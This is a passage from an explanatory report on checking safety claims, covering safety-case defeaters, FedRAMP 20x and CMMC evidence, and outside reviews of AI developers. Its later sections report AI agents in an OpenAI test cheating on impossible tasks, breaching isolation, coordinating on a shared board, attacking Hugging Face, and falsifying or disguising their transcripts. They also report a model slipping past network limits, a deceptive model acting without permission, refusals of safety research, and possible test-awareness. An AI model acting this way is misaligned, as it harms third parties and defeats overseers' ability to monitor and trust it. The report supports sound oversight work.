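Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, says researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. The main proposals are therefore to offset the bias by having someone look for "defeaters", information that casts doubt on any part of the argument.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. If the conclusion is that a fire in the Nimrod's bay would not destroy the aircraft, a rebutting defeater would be that the bay had no extinguisher. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the conclusion without showing that it is false, for example that the safety case relied on old drawings and nobody had looked inside the bay.

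*Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes that people writing a safety case search systematically for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt its argument, and record them in the case with any answers. Outside reviewers help reduce bias, but they usually arrive near the end, when the writers have settled on an argument. The paper also describes a "countercase", which argues that the system is unsafe. Someone writing a countercase for the Nimrod would have had a reason to look for fuel leaks and hot surfaces.

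*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) accepts that developers will build the strongest case they can for safety, and adds a "negative case" of defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. *Defeater Cards* (2026) provides a standard form for recording each defeater, including who raised it, when it might arise, how to deal with it and what risk would remain. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how outside reviewers used lists of defeaters to find gaps in an AI developer's argument.

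A list of defeaters could still fail the way the Nimrod's list of hazards did. Authors who think the system is safe may write down only doubts they can easily answer, and managers may approve the case while serious doubts are still open. The regulator could reduce this risk by letting outsiders add defeaters and refusing approval while any serious ones remain unresolved.

Researchers could test whether defeaters help without waiting for accidents. They could plant errors in a set of safety cases, such as a reference to an extinguisher that doesn't exist, then ask some reviewers to list defeaters and others to review the cases as usual. The reviewers would need access to the equipment as well as the documents, because they might not discover from the documents alone that the extinguisher was missing.

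## Cloud providers and defence contractors: from written plans to tested controls

A computer system is easier to check remotely than an aircraft, because software can read the settings of thousands of servers in minutes. A regulator can therefore test whether a security measure exists instead of relying on a written description. The US government now wants this kind of evidence from companies that sell it cloud services. It also planned to have outside assessors check the security of defence contractors, which had previously assessed themselves, but it suspended that plan in July 2026.

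### The older route through FedRAMP

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses the security of cloud services so that federal agencies can reuse the results. Under its older route, Rev5, a provider writes a System Security Plan explaining how its service meets each item on a long list of security requirements, known as controls. An independent assessor examines the service and writes a report. After approval, the provider sends monthly updates to FedRAMP.

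Writing the plan makes a provider consider every control, and the assessor's report adds an outside view. But a plan can describe a firewall that nobody installed, just as the Nimrod's safety case described a fire suppression system that did not exist. FedRAMP now tells assessors that documentation "cannot prove that a measure exists or works".

The assessor's report also goes out of date. Engineers may change a cloud service several times a day, so a report written in March cannot cover the servers they add in June. *Automating the RMF* (Teuscher, 2025), a field report by an industry participant in the pilot of the new route, argues that manual, point-in-time assessment struggled to keep pace with cloud services.

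### How FedRAMP 20x works

FedRAMP announced a new route, 20x, in March 2025 and published the full rules in June 2026 after two pilots. An application goes roughly as follows:

1. The provider decides how its service will meet 46 "key security indicators". These are short statements of a desired result, such as encrypted information or a log of every change to the service.
2. The provider describes its measures in a Security Decision Record, which replaces the System Security Plan. If it does not follow a rule, it must explain why and what risk this creates for customers.
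3. The provider checks that each measure is in place ("verification") and that it works ("validation"). FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) gives the example of a firewall. The provider would show that the blocking rules exist, then use traffic data to show that the firewall is blocking traffic.
4. An independent assessor carries out both kinds of check on the running service, and repeats them at least once a year.
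5. The provider submits a package that it has verified and validated within the previous seven days, and FedRAMP decides whether to certify the service.

FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) requires the provider to supply the record in two versions, one for people and one in JSON, a text format that software can process. With machine-readable evidence, a reviewer can run a program that compares this month's file with last month's and lists every server that has disappeared. Doing that by hand with two long documents could take days.

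Providers must also keep repeating their checks. In the pilots, FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* required software checks every three or seven days, depending on the security level, and checks of non-machine resources every three months. Providers had to treat any failure as a vulnerability. It is unclear whether the final rules keep these intervals. Services in Class C, the most demanding class now open to 20x applicants, must supply daily figures for up to the past year, if they have them. FedRAMP made summaries of past figures optional for the less demanding Class B in October 2026.

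Some indicators describe activities more than results. Of the 46 in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026), 27 mention reviewing something, such as limits on network traffic or executive support for security. A provider could complete all these reviews without fixing anything, so an agency needs to see what the reviews found as well as evidence that they took place.

FedRAMP now also tells assessors to examine the measures themselves, including the underlying code where appropriate, and not to "simply review documentation or screenshots". If a provider uses a program to check its accounts, the assessor must check that program, because a faulty one could report success every day. The pilot rules also required assessors to check whether the provider's tests covered the whole service.

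Providers still hire their assessors from a list of recognised firms, much as Gujarat's plants hired their auditors. Assessors may advise the companies they assess, as long as this does not compromise their objectivity. The rules for independent assessment do not include random repeat checks by a second team. Such checks helped expose false readings in Gujarat. However, FedRAMP reviews each application itself, and the assessor must confirm that the provider has not changed the meaning of the findings.

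### Three kinds of evidence about logging in

One indicator calls for secure passwordless login where feasible, and otherwise strong passwords with phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides a password. A code sent by text message is a weak second proof, because the user may type it into a fake website. A physical security key prevents this by working only with the real site.

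Suppose a provider has 2,000 accounts, of which 1,945 use security keys, 40 use text-message codes and 15 use only a password. An assessor might see any of the following:

| Evidence | What the assessor sees | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Policy statement | A rule that everyone must use phishing-resistant login | Whether anyone has switched it on |
| Screenshot | A settings page with the rule switched on | Which accounts are exempt, and whether the setting has changed since |
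| Live query of all accounts | The login method for each of the 2,000 accounts | Whether other accounts exist outside the list |

The policy and the screenshot could both be genuine without showing the 15 accounts protected only by a password. An assessor who checked 25 accounts at random would have only about a 17% chance of finding at least one of the 15. A query of all 2,000 accounts would find every one.

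But the provider usually writes the query, and a query limited to current employees would miss accounts used by contractors or software. The pilot rules called for providers to specify which people or machines each check covered. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* gave the example of employees with privileged access who belong to the administrators' group. A check limited to that group would miss anyone who had gained privileged access without joining it.

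An assessor can look for missing accounts by comparing the list with payroll records and an inventory of servers. The assessor can also test the login rule by trying to log in with only a password.

### Faster approvals, but no evidence of fewer breaches

FedRAMP completed 144 authorisations in the year to September 2025 and cleared its backlog, according to its official timeline. The first 20x pilot had produced only 12 authorisations, from 26 submissions, so most of the 144 came through the older route. In a letter published in December 2025, FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, said it was processing Rev5 packages faster than its 30-day target (FedRAMP, 2025). That target covers only FedRAMP's own processing, not the provider's preparation time.

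The second pilot, for services needing a moderate level of security, began on 18 November 2025 and produced its first approvals on 6 March 2026. By late April, it had initially approved 8 of 14 submissions. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) gave dates in August for opening applications to other providers and set 11 June 2027 as the last day for new Rev5 applications. On 1 December 2026, FedRAMP announced initiatives to close out the remaining Rev5 certifications. Searches found no official count of 20x certifications since August and no official figure for how long they take.

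Searches also found no evaluation showing fewer breaches at services approved through 20x. FedRAMP (2026) reviewed the second pilot mainly in terms of speed, ease of use and participants' opinions. The participants were also unusual, because the pilot was open only to companies that had passed the first one, certain AI services, and providers of tools such as compliance software. Companies that sell compliance software are probably better than most at producing evidence of compliance.

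As with aircraft accidents, comparing breach rates would take years, and companies don't always notice breaches. FedRAMP could learn more quickly by hiring security testers to attack a random sample of services approved through each route, then comparing the weaknesses they found.

FedRAMP does run one simple live test of every service. On 7 July 2026 it emailed the security contacts it had on file, and 652 services responded. Ten failed the test despite several follow-up messages, and FedRAMP began the process of revoking their certifications (FedRAMP, 2026). The test shows whether FedRAMP could reach a provider in an emergency, which an address in a security plan does not. It does not assess the security of the provider's servers.

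### The defence department's suspended assessments

Defence contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical drawings, must follow a federal security standard. Many assess themselves and send their scores to a government database. A perfect score is 110, and contractors lose up to five points for each requirement they don't meet, so scores can be negative.

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) was supposed to add more outside checks. According to Mondaq's *More CMMC Concerns Highlighted in the New GAO Report*, it has three levels:

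- Level 1 covers basic safeguards, which contractors assess themselves every year.
- Level 2 covers sensitive unclassified information, with a self-assessment or an outside assessment every three years.
- Level 3 covers more critical information, with an assessment by the government.

The programme's first phase began in November 2025 and relied mainly on self-assessment. The second, due on 10 November 2026, would have greatly expanded the use of outside assessments at Level 2. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, suspended the second phase on 13 July. Its *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) confirmed that the self-assessment requirements would stay.

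A memo of 3 September told contracting officers to remove requirements for outside assessments from existing contracts and open competitions, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*. The department was due to finish reviewing the programme on 11 September, but searches found no published outcome.

The department's main reason was the burden on small companies. The Small Business Administration, a federal agency, estimated that certification would cost a small firm $593,800 with an outside assessment and $388,600 with a self-assessment. If these figures describe similar firms, a firm that assessed itself would still pay about two-thirds as much, so much of the burden may come from meeting and documenting the requirements.

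The shortage of assessors was a more serious obstacle. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon CMMC Pause Explained* (2026) reports more than 120,000 affected small contractors and about 100 approved assessors. If all of those contractors needed an outside assessment every three years, each assessor would have to do about 400 a year, or more than one a day.

DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025) examined how the department approved the assessors themselves. According to Reuters' *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks* (2026), the audit found that the department had not effectively implemented its procedures for checking that assessment firms met all the requirements. This makes the firms' certificates less reliable as evidence, though it doesn't show that the firms did poor work.

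Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, argued in September that compliance is only a check at one point in time and "doesn't equal security". But the self-assessments the department kept are also checks at one point in time, and they are less independent. FedRAMP responded to a similar problem by requiring more frequent testing.

### False scores and false-claims lawsuits

Searches found no official audit that rechecked a sample of contractors' self-assessed scores. The best available figures come from a survey commissioned by CyberSheath, which helps contractors comply and has an interest in finding problems. The share of contractors extremely or very confident that their score was accurate fell from 89% to 65%, while average scores reached a record high, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*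 (2026).

Contractors may have lost confidence because they read the requirements more closely while preparing for outside assessments and discovered that their old scores were too generous. The scores did not necessarily become less accurate. But when a third of contractors are less than very confident in their own scores, the government has good reason to check them.

Forensic Legibility's *Federal Contract Eligibility Granted on a Security Score*, an anonymous online analysis, describes a legal settlement with a contractor that had reported a positive security score when its own evaluation had produced −142. One case cannot show how common such false scores are.

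The False Claims Act lets the government sue over false scores. It can recover three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers. Mondaq's *DoW Review Pauses Parts Of The CMMC Program* (2026) points out that the suspension of outside assessments leaves this liability in place.

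As with Medicare attestations, penalties deter false statements only if the government has a reasonable chance of discovering them. Suppose a contractor avoids $388,600 in compliance costs by overstating its score and wins a $1 million contract. If a court treats the whole payment as the government's loss, the contractor owes $3 million. Cheating would save money on average if the chance of having to pay was below 13%. Other penalties and the loss of future contracts would lower that threshold, while it would rise if the court found a smaller loss.

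Whistleblowers make detection more likely because employees may know the real score. But an honest internal assessment can become evidence against a company that reports a better score, so managers may prefer not to look closely. The law partly addresses this by treating deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard for the truth as knowledge.

### What providers choose to measure, and who can afford it

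One objection to 20x is that providers will automate whatever is easiest to measure. Software can count unpatched servers within minutes, but it cannot easily judge whether engineers would notice an unusual attack or whether a manager would shut down a profitable service to stop one. Trust Swiftly, a vendor that wants providers to focus more on checking people's identities, makes this objection in *Operationalizing NIST IAL3 as a Continuous FedRAMP 20x Key Security Indicator*.

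FedRAMP's rules partly address this. Assessors must cover all the indicators every year, including those that software cannot measure, and are expected to interview engineers and test their explanations. But in the second pilot, assessors were unsure how deeply to test and how much of the service to cover.

Providers can also largely choose their own measures. FedRAMP's guidance page *Key Security Indicators* says it is "intentionally vague" about what providers should do, because cloud services differ, and it rarely sets specific numbers. It also tells providers they are competing to show agencies better metrics. That gives them a reason to improve security, but also to choose flattering measures. If one provider reported how quickly it fixes known flaws and another reported what share of its servers it scans, an agency could not tell from those figures which service was safer. FedRAMP could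 let providers choose most of their measures but require everyone to report a few in the same way, such as the share of all accounts without phishing-resistant login.

Automation may save small cloud companies time, but there are no official figures on whether it makes assessment cheaper. FedRAMP considered requiring companies to report assessment costs but decided in February 2026 not to for now. A small defence manufacturer may gain much less from automation, because it may depend on old factory machines that security software cannot easily query. Davies said CMMC had not addressed how to protect a manufacturing line.

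The Department of War could check small contractors without requiring every one of them to hire an assessor. It has kept "select government-led assessments" during the suspension. If it chose 200 contractors at random for these, it could estimate the share of overstated scores to within about seven percentage points. Contractors would also know they could be chosen, but with more than 120,000 firms, the chance in any year would be tiny unless the department also targeted suspicious scores.

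## AI developers' safety claims and the outside checks made so far

AI developers mostly judge their own safety, as many defence contractors do, and publish the results in three main kinds of document. A safety framework is the developer's policy on dangerous capabilities. A system card accompanies a new model and describes the developer's tests, their results and the model's safeguards. A risk report argues that the danger from a developer's models is acceptably low, much as a safety case does.

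These documents contain three types of claim, and an outsider would have to check each type differently:

- Promises about conduct. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has promised to "halt further development" at critical levels of capability if its safeguards fall short. To check this, an outsider needs records of what the company decided and when.
- Measurements of a model. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company says its Astra model has reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. This means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Another tester could repeat the tests on the same model.
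- Assertions that safeguards work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes network barriers that cut the computers used for training off from the internet. An outsider could test the barriers by trying to get through them.

In late 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. They would base the levels partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words, so a lower score is better. OpenAI published its models' scores, but they come from its internal code and outsiders cannot verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub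 Pachocki, acknowledges that the scores are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

### Scoring the written promises

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria. The researchers work at SaferAI, which assesses AI companies' risk management. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each one from 0% (the framework does not mention it) to 100%, giving "we will" more credit than "we may consider". They weighted the criteria by importance within four areas, then weighted the areas equally.

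| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Median of 12 developers | Best existing provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 21% | 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 41% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 18% | 54% |

The last column shows the score a company would get if it copied the best provision any of the 12 had written for each criterion. That score is three times the median.

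Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, came first because of its governance score. For example, it has a named officer responsible for carrying out its framework. It scored the same on analysing risks as xAI, which came joint eighth overall. Cohere came last with 8%.

Some gaps appeared in nearly every framework. Almost no developer promised to look for kinds of risk it had not already listed. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many relied on unmeasurable terms such as "severe". The median score for measures to show that a model will not escape human control was 6%. Anthropic and OpenAI also allowed themselves to judge their safeguards against those of competitors. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its requirements if another company had already built an equally dangerous model without equivalent protection.

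All 12 developers scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators write their findings independently and without suppression. Seven also scored zero on internal audit.

The exact ranking matters less than these gaps. Scoring takes judgement, and SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Another project, AI Lab Watch, also gave Google DeepMind 20% but gave Meta 5%, because it counted evidence besides frameworks. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced with version 3 in February 2026.

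The study grades written commitments, so it cannot show whether companies keep them. A company that ignored its excellent framework would score higher than a careful company with a vague one. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card (also called a system card). Grok 4 also exceeded the cybersecurity thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and xAI left those thresholds out of the final version. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell which developers follow their own rules.

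OpenAI's promise to halt came close to being tested in August 2026, when the company decided that Astra might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused one type of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. It let some Astra work continue where the computing environment met new security standards. OpenAI says the delays were costly. But because OpenAI itself decided which work was safe enough to continue, outsiders could confirm that it had slowed down but not whether the slowdown was sufficient.

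### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Some outside checks have gone beyond what developers publish. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. For its first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw both the redacted and unredacted drafts.

Anthropic defines "sabotage" as actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Its report on Claude Opus 4.6 covered eight ways this could happen, such as a model secretly corrupting the training data of its successors. Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It supplied the unredacted report and a draft of its own internal review for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), and answered more than two dozen questions.

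METR agreed with the overall conclusion and with the finding that five of the eight routes added little risk, and it mostly agreed about the other three. But it was "uncertain" about one of Anthropic's main supporting claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. METR thought the model might recognise that the test scenarios were artificial and behave better in them. It also pointed to some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic had missed in its assessment, which suggested there might be more.

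With private access, METR learned of problems that the public could not have found. Anthropic told METR that an experiment testing whether Opus 4.6 could secretly complete a suspicious side task had methodological problems, and that the model had probably done worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected faults. Anthropic also disclosed that an automated scan for harmful incentives had failed to run on 4% of the model's training environments. Anthropic staff had done a basic check of those by hand.

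A second review covered Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that its limits could no longer be measured with them. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

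METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several faults in the survey. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so sixteen employees who each put the chance at 40% would all have chosen it. Employees were also told in the survey's introduction that Anthropic would use the survey to help decide whether the model had crossed a danger threshold.

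Five of the 16 participants did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted them, after which four put the chance below 50% and the fifth never directly answered the question. Anthropic nevertheless reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, which METR (2026) called a miscount. Because Anthropic followed up only on answers that implied higher risk, it could correct only mistakes that overstated the risk. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it received only summaries of those conversations.

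METR agreed that the risk was very low but judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it. It relied instead on its own tests and on the absence of credible reports, after months of use, that Opus 4.6 had automated any dangerous field of research. Some of the confidence in the earlier sabotage review also rested on weeks of uneventful public use. All of this evidence appeared only after Anthropic had released the model, so a regulator could not have used it to decide whether to allow the release.

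METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement for the second review. Anthropic could remove sensitive information or veto publication altogether. It did neither, and METR published a version that described the miscount. Anthropic also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if it had never been published. METR wants to remove the general veto in future.

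These reviews happen only if someone requests them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, can request an outside review of a risk report. The newsletter writer thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report.

### Tests across several companies

Reviewing one company's argument cannot show whether its competitors are any safer. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered AI agents used inside the companies. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, for example by writing and running code. METR assessed whether such agents might deliberately cause harm by examining what they could do, why they might try to cause harm and whether they would have the opportunity.

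The companies let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts. They also showed METR private evidence about how they control agents. According to METR, each company received a private report and could decide which of its private evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over the public report. These are better terms than the veto Anthropic had, although a company could still stop METR from publishing the private evidence behind an unwelcome finding. METR said no company had removed anything important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted it.

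The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests models before and after release. In a passage of its sabotage report that METR quotes, Anthropic wrote that earlier Claude models sometimes refused to help with AI safety research. Anthropic had not found this a significant obstacle in its own work, but said the refusals were especially common in the institute's tests. The passage gives no figures and does not explain what access the institute had, who chose the tests or what the institute could publish, so it provides little evidence of how independent the testing was.

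### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, which it had meant to isolate from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Many of the agents had accidentally been given impossible tasks and began looking for ways to cheat. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked.

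A small test can easily miss this kind of failure. Suppose each agent independently has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a gap in its containment. A trial with 50 agents would have about a 5% chance of revealing the gap. With 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one finds it is about 70%, and if the agents can communicate, that agent can share the discovery with the rest.

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but returned twice, for six days in total. After they asked how OpenAI had compiled the data it gave them and pointed out that it was incomplete, OpenAI gave them a fuller set. In the end they had the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of each agent's actions and reasoning.

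The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as "often-unreliable". The agents under investigation had also falsified some of the transcripts, much as nursing homes can leave falls out of their records. These agents had researched how to tamper with their own transcripts because they believed the scoring system would read them. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale.

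OpenAI decided which dates the investigation covered, and the investigators had seven specific questions to answer. They did not examine earlier incidents during training or a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, except for a general description of the scope and terms. OpenAI did not pay METR but gave it computing credits that METR valued at about $400,000.

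| Check | What METR could see | Who chose the material | Control over publication | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's claims about automated research | The survey questions, summaries of follow-up conversations and other private evidence | Anthropic, though METR could ask questions | Anthropic could redact or veto, and did neither | Agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate |
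| Assessment of four companies | Internal models, their reasoning and private evidence | METR ran its own tests, and companies supplied other evidence | Companies approved the release of private evidence but had no editorial control | Assessed risks across the companies, not one developer's report |
| Investigation of the Hugging Face incident | Agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts | OpenAI set the dates and supplied the data, adding more after METR raised gaps | OpenAI could redact non-public information | Showed in detail how isolation between agents had failed |

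The investigators did not see OpenAI's report on the incident before publication and did not check its claims, so their findings neither confirm nor contradict OpenAI's account as a whole.

### Containment after July

After the attack, OpenAI strengthened the isolation of untrusted code, restricted network access and began continuous security testing, all by mid-August. It also extended its monitoring to more of the models' activity, aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern appearing.

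On 20 September a research model in training got past the network restrictions through a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The barriers failed again within weeks of the changes, although OpenAI had not yet moved all its work to the new environments and this failure was much smaller than July's.

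OpenAI wrote in November that the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not rely on isolation alone. It now has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training environment, and monitors all internal uses in which models operate tools. It also says that it can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command. An outsider could easily test that claim by having OpenAI issue the command at a random moment and timing how long the output takes to stop. It would be harder to test whether OpenAI would notice a problem in time to issue the command.

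In September, OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did worse than its predecessor on the company's own tests of alignment, or how well a model does what people want. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that the model was more deceptive about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Outsiders learn very little from a test that no model ever fails, so this failure makes OpenAI's tests somewhat more credible, though it does not show how many problems they miss.

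### OpenAI's call for safety cases

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers have structured safety documentation before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning. In this training, a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success, so it can learn to cheat if cheating earns the reward. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says the documentation would ideally be a full safety case, but calls this an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

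The proposal includes some specific measures. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several, including:

- checking training data for tasks that reward cheating
- tracking how often a model recognises that it is being tested, with limits that would block further progress
- attacking the containment with versions of the model still in training, to find gaps
- storing agents' transcripts so that nobody can change them later
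- pausing a run automatically when a serious alert could mean harm

These measures could provide performance evidence for a safety case. A developer could show, for example, how many escape attempts it staged and how many succeeded. Permanent storage would protect a transcript from later changes, but not from an agent that disguised its actions during recording, as some did in July. Investigators would also need a separate record from the computers the agents ran on.

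Under OpenAI's proposal, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. The reviewers would include a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers running the training would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. The veto gives a doubtful manager real power, but all the reviewers listed work for the company that wants the run to go ahead. The Nimrod's safety case had an outside adviser, who approved it without reading the reports, so an outside reviewer would help only if that person examined the evidence.

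The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not a model's later use inside or outside the company. The July attack began during an evaluation, so OpenAI would need similar safety cases for evaluations to cover another attack like it. A safety case is also harder to make for training than for a finished system, because the model changes during the run. An argument that was sound at the start may be wrong a few weeks later, so developers would need to keep testing it.

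OpenAI said in November that it had introduced safety cases. Without a published case, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI's cases contain strong evidence or resemble the collections of documents that Haddon-Cave criticised.

### Why developers limit access

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some evidence private, since details of how a model was trained could help competitors and a description of a security weakness could help attackers. Anthropic removed five passages from the public version of its Opus 4.6 sabotage report. It said four contained intellectual property and the fifth was a matter of public safety.

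METR read all five omitted passages and largely agreed with leaving them out. It thought that publishing them would harm Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, but that Anthropic could have released some of the information in one of them. One of the four passages labelled as intellectual property contained none, though it was commercially sensitive. It is a good compromise to have a reviewer read the full text and report whether the omissions matter, provided the developer cannot remove the reviewer's opinion of them.

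Access also depends on the company's goodwill. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR said it knew that a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. This affected some of its decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, although it stood by its conclusions. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so METR had to paraphrase others.

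Critics replied online that nobody in another industry would call such an investigation independent. They objected that it covered a narrow range of dates and questions, and that the investigators could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated. They also worried that the AI used to analyse the transcripts came from OpenAI and had itself played a minor part in the incident. Some wanted a law requiring companies, after serious incidents, to let in investigators with powers like those of air crash investigators.

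Some of these objections are stronger than others. OpenAI let the investigators return twice and gave them more data when they asked. A company trying only to protect its reputation might have refused. But readers have to trust that OpenAI would have done the same if the findings had been worse, because METR could not have forced it to.

According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to go much further and establish whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR thinks such an investigation could take weeks or months and would require deep access, while a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner.

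Developers may also benefit from stronger checks on their competitors. According to InfoCom, OpenAI says that pausing training put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other companies applied comparable standards. OpenAI could not have found this out by reading those companies' frameworks.

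## Laws and agreements that would subject AI developers to outside checks

METR could review Anthropic and OpenAI only because the companies allowed it. Laws in the EU, California, New York and Illinois require, or will soon require, large developers to disclose safety information. In September 2026, several companies also voluntarily promised to let outsiders check their work.

| Regime | What the developer provides | When | To whom | Who verifies it | What follows if it is false |
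|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical documents and, for the riskiest models, test results, risk assessments and incident reports | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | The European Commission's AI Office; some items go to customers or the public | The AI Office, which can evaluate a model itself | Fines |
| Illinois SB 315 | A safety framework, a report on each new model, incident reports and an annual audit | Model reports by the day of release, incident reports within 72 hours, audits from 2028 | The public and state officials | An auditor that the developer hires | Civil penalties |
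| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | A safety framework | California's law is in force; New York's starts in January 2027 | The public | No required auditor | Civil penalties |
| White House accord | Evidence about its safety controls | No deadline | An outside auditor, who reports to a board committee | The auditor | No legal penalty under the accord |
| Anthropic's agreement with METR | Access close to an employee's | Since October 2026 | METR | METR | No announced penalty |
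| OpenAI's agreements with four assessors | Access to agreed models, data and staff | Since November 2026 | The four assessors | The assessors, each on its own topic | No announced penalty |

The table leaves out two other Californian laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, because they mainly concern auditors.

### The European Union

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, require every developer to write technical documentation and publish a summary of its training material. A developer must also tell companies that build on its model what the model can and can't do. Developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning those that could cause large-scale harm, must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack, as the news site Arab48 explains.

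A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it. Developers of the riskiest models describe their precautions in a "Safety and Security Framework", where they must name who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) has a detailed checklist for assigning these roles. An official could use it to confirm that a company has appointed a head of assurance, but would need other records to find out whether that person has ever raised an objection.

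The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. The first covered safety, including security, outside evaluations of models, and how developers monitor models after release. The Commission has not named its recipients. The second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

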